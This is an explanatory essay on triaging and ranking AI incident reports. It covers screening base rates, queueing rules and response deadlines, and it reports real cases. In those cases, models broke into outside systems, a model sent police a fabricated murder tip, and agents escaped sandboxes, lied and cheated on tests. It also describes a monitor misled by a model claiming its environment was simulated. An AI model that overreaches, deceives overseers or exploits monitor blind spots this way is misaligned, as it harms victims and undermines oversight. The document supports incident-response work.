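A blank field should mean "unknown". A sorter who reads a blank under "systems affected" as "none" will rank the worst-documented cases lowest, even though a carelessly set up test may be both badly documented and dangerous.

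Merging duplicates saves a lot of work. NASA combines reports of the same event into one record. In 2016 it matched 28% of all reports to "unique events", which probably means those reports described events that someone else had also reported. It treats the extra reports as useful, because a pilot and a controller who saw the same near-collision each know things the other doesn't.

The savings may be larger for AI incidents because one fault can set off many flags. Suppose the invented team opens 240 cases in a day and finds that 150 come from a single broken test environment. Merging those 150 into one case leaves 91. The team still can't finish them all in a day, but it falls short by 19 hours of work instead of 168.

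Merging can also hide a serious case among similar minor ones. If 149 runs in the broken environment tried a dead link and one more reached a real company, a reviewer who opens one run at random will almost certainly see a harmless one. The merged case should take the rank of its most serious member, and a person or a program must check every member for signs of outside harm before the case is closed. If the sorter isn't sure that two flags have the same cause, linking them as related cases is safer than merging them.

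### Why most machine flags are false

No team can read millions of logs, so AI developers use software, including other AI models, for the first pass. Language models can do some of this work reasonably well. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sorts public reports of AI incidents by type of risk and rates the severity of the harm. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a rating one or two points away from a human's. Some disagreements were much wider, and in some of those the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

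An error of one or two percentage points matters more in a search for something very rare than in a database. Suppose that 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, and that a screen catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In ten million runs, 100 are harmful and the screen catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 100,000. Reviewers therefore receive roughly 100,100 flags, of which about one in 1,050 is a harmful run.

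The general formula is Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the share of runs that are harmful (the base rate), $s$ the share of harmful runs that the screen catches, and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When harmful runs are this rare, the false-flag rate $f$ matters much more than the catch rate $s$. Catching every harmful run would raise the chance that a flagged run is harmful to only one in 1,001. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about one in 12. At an hour per flag, the invented team would need more than two weeks to check 1,050 flags and find one harmful run.

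Developers can lower the false-flag rate by adding a second screen that checks only the runs the first one flagged. If the second screen has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both screens will flag about 1,090 of the ten million runs, and 90 of those will be harmful. But the two together will miss ten harmful runs in a hundred instead of five. Two screens built on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes, in which case the second will remove fewer false flags than this.

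The base rate also differs greatly between kinds of runs. The blog rud.is (2026) summarises a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and models acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. If the screen in the example had the same error rates on runs like these, about nine in ten flags would be correct. A team should therefore separate its runs by risk before screening them, and have people investigate the flags from the riskiest group first.

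A screen can also be useless in the cases where a team needs it most. Anthropic has classifiers that block hacking by users of its released models. When it later tried them on three break-ins that had happened during its cybersecurity tests, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each one. But Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in such tests, because the model is told to hack something and they would flag far too much.

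### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic has searched for rare incidents on a larger scale than anyone else has described in public. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, Anthropic found the three break-ins mentioned earlier. They took place in six of the 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet.

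Anthropic used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In that set they found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of one model had broken into other people's systems.

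Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52, that had simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

The two-stage design was sensible. At two minutes per transcript, the hypothetical team would have needed more than eleven years, working every day, to review all 9.2 million. Even if Claude wrongly flagged only 1% of them, the team would have had 92,000 transcripts to check, which would have taken another 43 days.

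The result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A screen that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than something new. The first stage looked for internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that did damage inside Anthropic's own systems. The search is therefore good evidence that there were few other break-ins like the four, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

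### When a monitor reads the model's excuses

A language model used as a screen can make a mistake that a search for web addresses can't. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. This monitor reads transcripts after the event, including the model's written reasoning, and a second filter then checks what the monitor flags.

In the worst incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only what the model had been told, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Anthropic had also taken similar statements by its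 models at face value at first, and later revised its explanation of the incidents.

Seeing a model's reasoning can also help a monitor. In another of the incidents, the monitor would have flagged the transcript, probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The actions alone looked much like an ordinary exercise. A safer design would run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag a transcript if either result looks bad. This would produce more false flags, so it would suit high-risk runs better than all 481 million.

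Mylius had a milder version of the same problem with news reports. Commentary in the original articles led his tool to misclassify incidents, so he had it rate severity from a structured list of the harms alone. People who sort cases could likewise judge an event's severity from what happened, before reading anyone's account of why it was fine.

Different monitors also missed different incidents. A classifier that Anthropic built to stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked 66% of the actions in the incident that the other monitor missed, but only 7% in the incident where the actions looked ordinary. A developer that could run only one of them would have had to guess in advance which kind of incident to expect.

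Even when software correctly flags a problem, a reviewer may dismiss it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that flagged faulty training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns by earning rewards). People had to rule on each flag, and by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

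Carelessness from seeing mostly false alarms can't be the whole explanation here, because real faults were common. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments that April and checked them, it flagged more than 10% for problems. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Any team can do a simple version of this by requiring a written reason for each dismissal, and a second reader when the possible harm is serious.

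### Checking what the sort threw away

Every first sort leaves many reports that nobody reads. The team can only learn what these reports contain by reading some of them, so it should pick cases at random and give each a full review. A second quick look would probably lead to the same mistake as the first.

If reviewers find nothing serious, they can work out how bad the pile might still be. Suppose that a share $p$ of the discarded cases is serious. The chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%, and for large samples it is close to

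$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a sample of 3,000 discarded cases contains no serious ones. The upper bound on the rate of serious cases among those discarded is then about 0.1%, because at a higher rate the sample would probably have included at least one.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many transcripts are set aside. Anthropic's first stage set aside about 472 million. If someone had read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing serious, there could still be about 472,000 serious ones among them. The real number might well be zero, but reviewers couldn't tell that from the sample. To lower the bound to 100 serious transcripts, they would have to read about 14 million, which is more than Claude read in the second stage.

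Sampling works much better when few cases have been set aside. Suppose the invented team's first sort sets aside 1,500 of the surge's 2,400 cases. If the team fully reviews 100 of them and finds nothing serious, up to 45 serious cases could remain. Reviewing 300 lowers that figure to 15 but takes 300 hours, more than four days of the team's capacity. A reasonable compromise is to review a few each day and combine the results, as long as the sorting rules stay the same.

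Sampling is also a poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed its test runs only afterwards, by running automated checks on a sample. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six harmful runs.

A team can raise its chances of finding reports that were wrongly set aside by adding a second sample that deliberately favours cases with blank fields, cases that just missed the threshold, and runs from new test environments. The team has to keep this sample separate from the random one, because the formula holds only for cases picked at random.

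Neither sample would have included the transcript of Anthropic's fourth incident in July, because it was not among the 141,006. Staff came across it when they assembled transcripts again for a different purpose. A review team can look for missing runs deliberately by comparing its list of screened runs with a list that someone else keeps, such as the bills for computing time.

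## Ranking the cases that need a person

The first sort leaves cases that only a person can settle, and in a surge there are still too many of them. For simplicity, suppose that all 240 cases reaching the hypothetical team each day are of this kind. They need 240 hours of review and the team has 72, so someone must choose which cases to review in that time.

Taking cases in order of arrival is the simplest way to choose. It requires no judgement, nobody can get a case moved up the queue by arguing for it, and the team will reach every case eventually if the surge ends. But a break-in has to wait behind every trivial flag that came in before it.

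### Three ways to order one day's cases

In the earlier examples, every case took an average of one hour. The table splits the same 240 hours into four classes whose cases take different amounts of time. A delay cost is the harm that one more day of waiting adds, measured in points the team made up to compare cases.

| Class | Cases a day | Hours each | Delay cost each | Delay cost per review hour |
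|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 0.4 | 6 | 15 |

Class A contains the ten serious cases a day from the earlier example, such as an agent that may still have access to another company's systems. Class D might be test accounts that someone forgot to close, which take a reviewer 24 minutes each to check and shut. If the team reviewed nothing, one day's cases would accumulate 3,400 points for every day they waited.

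The harm from delay can differ from severity, as it did for the caretaker's dead smoke alarm, but in this example both rank the classes in the same order. Ranking by severity therefore means starting with the class where delay does the most harm per case.

If the team reviews cases in order of arrival, it gets through about 30% of each class and removes 1,020 points of daily delay cost. If it reviews them in order of severity, it gets through all ten A cases in 40 hours and 16 B cases in the remaining 32, which removes 2,320 points.

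The team does slightly better if it ranks cases by delay cost divided by expected review time (the last column of the table). After the A cases, it reviews 80 D cases in 32 hours and removes 2,480 points. Queueing theorists call this the c-mu rule, where c is the cost of delay and mu ($\mu$) is the rate at which a reviewer finishes cases of that class, which is one divided by the review time.

### Why the c-mu rule works

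The proof only requires comparing two cases that stand next to each other in the queue. Suppose they take $t_1$ and $t_2$ hours to review, and each hour of waiting costs $c_1$ for one and $c_2$ for the other. If case 1 goes first, case 2 waits an extra $t_1$ hours, which costs $c_2 t_1$. If case 2 goes first, the extra cost is $c_1 t_2$. Everyone else in the queue waits the same time either way, because the pair takes $t_1 + t_2$ hours in total. Case 1 should therefore go first if

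$$c_2 t_1 < c_1 t_2, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \frac{c_1}{t_1} > \frac{c_2}{t_2}$$

When a B case and a D case are next to each other in the queue, reviewing B first makes D wait, which adds 6 × 2 = 12 to the total delay cost. Reviewing D first makes B wait, which adds only 20 × 0.4 = 8, so D goes first even though B is more severe. Any queue that is not in order of this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the total. Repeating these swaps leads to the c-mu order, so no other order can have a lower total.

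The proof assumes that one reviewer works through a fixed list without interruption, that review times and delay costs are known, that each hour of delay adds the same cost, and that no case has to be reviewed before another. Some of these assumptions matter less than others. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule, which it credits to W. E. Smith, to some costs that change over time. A Georgia Tech project, *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, found that the rule is nearly optimal when several machines share a batch of jobs and only the expected times are known, which is close to a review team's situation.

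Ranking is harder when cases depend on each other. According to the textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), finding the best order is NP-hard in general if some jobs must precede others or become available at different times, so no known method always finds it quickly for a long list. A team whose cases depend on each other can still start with the c-mu order, but can't assume it is the best one.

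The rule also leaves cases of the same class tied. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) proves that reviewers should take these cases in order of arrival, provided that the time already spent on a case doesn't help predict how much is left. So the invented team can rank its A cases above everything else and still treat them fairly among themselves by taking them in order of arrival.

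### How exact the ranking has to be

In the example, severity order provides most of the benefit because, like the c-mu rule, it starts with the A cases. It removes more than twice as much delay cost as arrival order. Dividing by review time adds only another 7%.

That 7% also depends on estimates that are probably not very good. Someone could score an A case three times too high and it would still rank first. But if a B case should score 30 points a day instead of 20, B and D would tie and the advantage over severity order would disappear. Since two trained reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only "fairly" on severity, a team would do better to sort cases into a few broad bands than to argue over whether one is worth 20 points or 25.

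Looking for a common cause may help more than improving the ranking. Suppose one setting left all 100 of the D accounts open, and a reviewer can find and fix it in two hours. This removes 600 points, or 300 per hour, which is a higher rate than even the A cases offer. After the fix and the A cases, the team has 30 hours left, enough for 15 B cases, and removes 2,900 points in total. Noticing the common cause gains 420 points, compared with 160 from switching from severity order to the c-mu rule.

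### When the severity is a guess

The example assumed that the team knew each case's class. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) studied queues in which a classifier predicts the class before a person sees the case. They proved that applying the c-mu rule as if the classifier were always right leads to higher costs than necessary, and that a better rule uses the average cost over the true classes, weighted by how often the classifier confuses them.

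The correction can be large when a few serious cases are mixed in with many minor ones. If one in twenty of the cases labelled C were really an A, the average C case would account for 11.9 points a day and take 1.15 hours. Its ratio would be 10.3 instead of 2, slightly higher than a B case's. A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for ranking, because labelling an A as a C does far more damage than labelling a C as a B.

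Lee and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated moderation queue built from real online comments. The rule did better than the best of 672 configurations of a program that learned its own ordering by trial and error. However, their proof is for a queue close to capacity, and a team in a surge is well past capacity.

Waiting sometimes reveals how severe a case is. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can deal with only one post. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, after which half of the videos do no more harm and the other half do 6 units per period for four more periods.

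A new video does more harm than a text post both now (3 against 2) and in total on average (15 against 10), so a reviewer who ranks by either figure always chooses the video. The reviewer then never gets to the text posts, which do an average of 10 in harm per period. If the reviewer instead waits one period to see which videos turn out badly and reviews only those, the average falls to 8, made up of 3 from each video's first period and 5 from the half of the text posts that the reviewer still has no time for.

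Under the full method, a platform estimates the value of its review capacity and uses that to decide whether a case is worth reviewing now or might be better left until more is known. Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, compared a simple version with three ranking methods that platforms already use. These rank posts by the probability that they break the rules, by that probability times recent views, or by that probability times predicted future views. With real YouTube viewing figures and invented probabilities, the simple version cut views of rule-breaking posts by at least 3.6%. It achieved the same reduction as the existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

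Waiting for more information makes sense only if little harm is likely in the meantime and the information will arrive without much work. For example, a flag from a closed test can wait if its automatic trace will finish overnight. If an agent may be inside another company's network, someone should contain it before investigating further, because the delay could allow serious harm and the investigation would take a lot of work.

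### How software security ranks flaws

Software companies have long had to rank security flaws, because researchers report them faster than most companies can repair them. The best-known ranking system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw, what access they would need beforehand and how much damage they could do, but not how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

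The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will use a security flaw in the next 30 days, and updates the estimate daily.

FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains CVSS and EPSS, compared the two systems on about 139,000 flaws, using attacks detected in October 2023. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 57% of the total, including 82% of the flaws that attackers used, but only 4% of its repairs would have been for flaws that attackers used. If it had fixed only flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 10%, it would have fixed 2.7% of the total, including 63% of the flaws that attackers used, and 65% of its repairs would have been for those flaws.

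Repairs chosen with EPSS were far more likely to fix flaws that attackers used, but EPSS missed more than a third of those flaws. The comparison counts only attacks that sensors detected, and the organisation that ran it also maintains EPSS. Still, neither problem could fully account for such a large difference in wasted effort.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed by Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers determine the action. In the version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the analyst considers whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The outcomes range from "track", which means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule,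 to "act", which means repairing it as soon as possible.

SSVC takes evidence of attacks as an input, so it makes no prediction that can be checked against later attacks. There is little published evidence on whether organisations that use it suffer fewer break-ins. Its advantage is that a second analyst can see which answer led to a decision and dispute that answer.

Many organisations combine these methods. CVSS remains a common starting point, but in 2021 CISA ordered US federal agencies to meet deadlines for fixing flaws on its list of those already under attack, whatever their CVSS scores.

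An incident team could separate severity from likelihood straight away. EPSS would be much harder to copy, because it was trained on thousands of flaws that attackers had exploited, whereas Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins. With so few examples, a short decision tree is more realistic than a statistical model.

### A simulation of AI incident reports

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) is the most direct attempt to compare ranking policies for AI incidents. It simulates a supervisory body that receives reports from ordinary users, organised public testing and experts, and has time for about half of the work.

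Each simulated report had a review cost, a damage figure and an "accessibility" score between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The simulation drew the number of reports from a Poisson distribution, review costs from a log-normal, accessibility from a beta and damage from a Pareto, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The table summarises the settings. A lower Pareto shape means more extreme values.

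| Setting | Users | Public testing | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reports a month | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Median review cost | 4.5 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Average accessibility | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Damage, Pareto scale | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Damage, Pareto shape | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The damage scales here come from the main text. The supplement gives different values (100, 150 and 250), and it is unclear which set produced the results.

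The four policies were to take reports in order of arrival, to take them at random, to favour those with the highest priority score, and to favour high scores while also spreading reviews across different types of risk. The score was

$$p = \log(1 + \text{accessibility} \times \text{damage})$$

Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times. Each run covered 15 months, and they used the first three to set the review capacity. The table gives averages for the reports that reviewers handled. The last column, which divides damage by review cost, is not in the paper.

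| Policy | Damage | Review cost | Priority score | Damage per unit of review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.60 | 3.25 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.17 | 3.22 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 559 | 11.18 | 4.81 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.67 | 4.54 | 47 |

The priority policy selected reports with about three times the damage of those taken in order of arrival. Its reports also took longer to review, so the damage per unit of review effort was about 2.4 times as high. Neither the random policy nor the arrival policy uses damage to select reports, yet their averages differ by 13%, so the 5% gap between the two priority policies in the last column may also be due to chance.

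These results largely follow from the settings. The simulation assumed that experts report more damaging problems, so a policy that favours damage was bound to favour experts. The results of a further model, in which people report more when reviewers handle their reports and less when they don't, also largely follow from its settings. Over time, expert reporting grew and user reporting shrank. Security and alignment problems became rarer, while problems with user experience and content moderation came back. Only users reported these last two types in the simulation, so any policy that neglected users would have neglected those problems too. The model shows clearly how a blind spot could develop, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

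### Whether the logarithm changes the ranking

Taking the logarithm does not change the order of a strict ranking, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The report with the highest product of accessibility and damage still comes first, although Cebrian and colleagues took the logarithm to keep a few extreme reports from dominating the scoring.

The logarithm does matter when someone adds scores or divides them by review time. The paper's formula for the priority policy picks the set of reports with the highest total score that fits the available capacity. Suppose ten hours are available. One report has a product of 1,000, which gives a score of 6.9, and takes all ten hours. Two others have products of 100, which give scores of 4.6 each, and take five hours each. The formula picks the two smaller reports because their scores add up to 9.2, although together they represent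 a fifth of the larger report's damage.

The invented team would do badly with this formula. If it took the logarithm of one plus each delay cost and divided by review time, the four classes would score as follows.

| Class | Delay cost per hour | Logarithm of (1 + delay cost) per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.33 |
| B | 10 | 1.52 |
| C | 2 | 1.10 |
| D | 15 | 4.86 |

The team would review all 100 D cases and 16 B cases, but no A cases. This would remove 920 points of delay cost, less than the 1,020 it removes by working in order of arrival.

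The simulation probably did not follow its published formula. The formula favours reports that take little effort to review, yet the priority policy chose those that took the most effort on average, as would happen if the program took reports in order of score. A team that wants to use the paper's score should also take reports in that order, or drop the logarithm.

The paper's check against real data is limited because nobody measured what harm any conversation did. Cebrian and colleagues applied two of the four policies, arrival order and highest priority, to 152,296 conversations with toxic content from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. The priority policy handled high-damage conversations earlier, but the researchers calculated damage and review cost from the same automatic toxicity scores, and accessibility from the number of turns. The check therefore shows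 only that the policy sorts by its own score, which it would do on any data. In a similar exercise on 10,165 annotated conversations, the average score of the handled reports rose from 0.57 to 0.63, with the same limitation.

### Rare cases that could be catastrophic

A formula based on averages is least reliable for events that are both very rare and very bad. Suppose a flag has a one in 10,000 chance of being the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. If such a theft did a million points of damage a day, the expected damage from each day of delay would be 100 points, half that of an A case. If it did ten million, the expected damage would be 1,000 points. Nobody can estimate the probability or the damage to within a factor of ten, so the flag's rank depends mostly on who makes the estimates.

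Fixed triggers avoid the guess. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) set out a framework that assesses incidents through eight criteria, in the light of the law as it stood in April 2026. They wrote it to decide which incidents need an international response, and it asks roughly these questions in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
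3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
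8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the incident escalates at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may notice that someone has copied its model's weights but not see what they do with the copy.

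The fourth question lets reviewers count small incidents together. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A reviewer who scored these images one at a time might never score one high enough to escalate it.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. It classified five as "escalate", two as "alert", which means sharing information, and three as "discard". It worked best on sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, such as an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well on psychological harm from chatbots, which had no clear beginning and fit the severity scale poorly. Neither that case nor the Grok images reached the "severe" level in any category on the detailed scale, so escalating them depended on judging the whole pattern.

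The test covered only ten incidents, which the framework's designers chose and assessed themselves. The order of the framework's questions also creates a risk. The framework discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may be reasonable for an international body, but a review team rarely knows the cause on the first day of a case, so it should ask about catastrophic harm first and treat an unconfirmed cause as unknown.

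A trigger must also fire rarely to be useful. If every attempt to escape a sandbox counted as loss of control, the 1.5% rate in the Opus 5.5 test would produce 15 emergencies per thousand runs. A trigger for successful escapes, or for any contact with an outside system, would leave reviewers time to respond to each case. The trigger only has to ensure that a senior person takes a quick look at the case, and that person can return it to the ordinary ranking.

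### Scoring what the agent tried to do

All these rankings start from harm. METR instead scores the AI agent's behaviour on two scales, overreach and deception, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

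METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies these scales to 44 incidents. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted people who were actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

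Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. These proportions are weak evidence about AI agents in general. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and chose 18 incidents from those tests because they looked interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published system cards, and companies may have missed worse incidents or kept them private.

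An incident can score high on METR's scales even when delaying its review would do little harm. If a model escaped from a test, lied about it and harmed nobody, the incident is important evidence about that model, but it may be safe to study it next week. The review is urgent, though, if the same model is still running elsewhere in the company. A team could therefore use the likely harm from delay to decide what to do today, and METR's scales to decide which finished incidents deserve a long investigation.

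High deception is also a reason to distrust a low severity rating, which may rest on the agent's own account of what it did.

### Holding hours back for neglected cases

Any strict ranking leaves the same cases at the bottom every day. Under the c-mu rule, the invented team would spend all ten days of the surge on A and D cases. By the end, 300 B cases and 1,000 C cases would be waiting unopened. If ordinary arrivals had the same mix of classes, the team would not reach its first C case until day 29.

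That might be the right decision if C cases really are minor, but the team would have no recent evidence that they are. It can't rely on the number of complaints either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how often harm occurs, how widely people use the system and how readily they report problems. Users who get no reply may stop reporting, which would make the category look as if it had improved.

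One solution is to give a case's delay more weight as the case ages, so that even a minor case eventually reaches the front. Ordering cases by deadline has a similar effect. In a long surge, though, this could fill the day with old cases.

Another option is to reserve some capacity for cases that the ranking would leave out. Suppose one of the twelve reviewers works only on C cases. In six hours she reviews six of them, which removes 12 points of delay cost, but the team leaves 15 D cases worth 90 points unreviewed. The total removed falls from 2,480 points to 2,402, or about 3%.

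She reviews 60 C cases over the ten days to check whether the team's ranking is right. If she picks them at random and none is serious, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in twenty C cases are serious. C cases would outrank B cases at roughly that rate, so 60 reviews are just about enough to justify leaving C at the bottom. If she finds two or three A cases among them, the team should move C up the same day.

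Some theory supports spending hours on learning. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) considers a scheduler that has to learn the delay costs of its classes as it works. It measures success by regret, the extra cost compared with a scheduler that knew the true costs and used the c-mu rule throughout. The aim is to keep regret growing more slowly than the total cost as the work increases. A team that never opens a C case can't correct its estimate of C's delay cost, so its regret could keep growing in step with the work.

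A quota sets a minimum share of reviews for each category, such as one type of risk or one source of reports. The diversity policy in Cebrian's simulation is a looser version of this, and it did little or no worse on damage per unit of review cost. Quotas suit a team that worries about ignoring a particular group, such as ordinary users. If there are many categories, quotas move many review hours from cases the team considers more urgent to low-ranked categories.

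Gomez and colleagues raise a deeper objection to numerical rankings, including their own severity levels. Putting deaths, distress and political manipulation on one scale requires a value judgement, and harms that are easy to count, such as property damage, tend to get more attention than diffuse ones. Handling cases in order of arrival also requires a value judgement, since it treats an hour of delay as equally bad for every case. The objection is still a good reason to publish the weights inside the organisation, and to let someone other than the person who set them choose which categories get reserved hours.

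## Setting time limits on response

A ranking orders cases but doesn't show how long any of them can safely wait. Under the c-mu rule, the invented team would not open its first C case until day 29, which could be too late. The team therefore also needs time limits, and it has to decide beforehand what to do when it misses one, because it will miss many in a surge.

### Five clocks

A single average response time can hide long delays, because a team that stops a break-in within ten minutes may still take a month to tell the victim. The table lists five response times separately, with limits the invented team might set for an A case, the most serious class.

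| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Limit for an A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The flag arrives | A named person confirms that they have it | 15 minutes |
| Containment | The flag arrives, if the activity may still be running | Someone has checked that the activity has stopped | 1 hour |
| First assessment | The flag arrives | Someone has recorded a rank and what is still unknown | 4 hours |
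| Notification | Someone has good reason to think the event reached outsiders | A person at the affected organisation replies | 24 hours |
| Closure | Someone opens the case | The file contains the findings, and every repair has an owner and a date | 30 days |

The figures are illustrative, and a limit of 15 minutes is realistic only if someone is on duty at night.

Each time limit should start from an event that a busy team can't put off. If the limit for first assessment started when a reviewer opened the case, unopened cases would never be late. Notification is harder to time because someone has to judge whether outsiders are involved, and a team with a backlog can delay that judgement. DORA, the EU's rules for computer incidents at financial firms, reduces this problem by setting two limits. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally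 within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The invented team could likewise add a limit requiring someone to decide within three days of the flag whether to notify anyone.

None of these time limits covers the time before an event is flagged. A team can't set a deadline for noticing an event it doesn't know about, but it can set one for searching, such as screening the logs of every run within seven days.

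### Two delays of about eighty days

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the time limits need to be separate. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. In July, an Anthropic model practising tasks on randomly selected web pages sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. An opinion article in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, gives the delays as 84 days for OpenAI and 72 for Anthropic.

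Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one day too many because it starts from the California date of the break-in, 18 June, and ends on the Australian date of OpenAI's email, 10 September. According to government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the break-in began between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California. The gap is 83 days in either time zone.

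The figure of 72 days is correct, but it covers only the time Anthropic took to find the tip, while OpenAI's 83 days also include the time it took to tell the victim. According to the police statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the tip was made on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police were notified on 7 October.

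| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until the developer knew | 54 days at most | 72 days |
| From then until it told the organisation affected | 29 days at least | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The figures for OpenAI's two periods are bounds because its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have known earlier.

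The two delays were almost equally long but needed different remedies. Most of Anthropic's delay came before anyone there knew of the tip, so only faster searching could have shortened it much. OpenAI knew about the hole in the portal for at least four weeks without telling the agency. The portal stayed online during that time, and anyone else who found the hole could have used it. The agency took the portal down only on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI's record. The tip did little damage because the police website had sorted it as spam and no detective saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also ended the automated test responsible.

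Services Australia lost time too. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, which the agency checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes. Staff saw the email after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the security hole on the fifth day and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard on the ninth day. The notification clock in the table therefore stops when a person replies, so that a sender who had heard nothing after a day would know to telephone.

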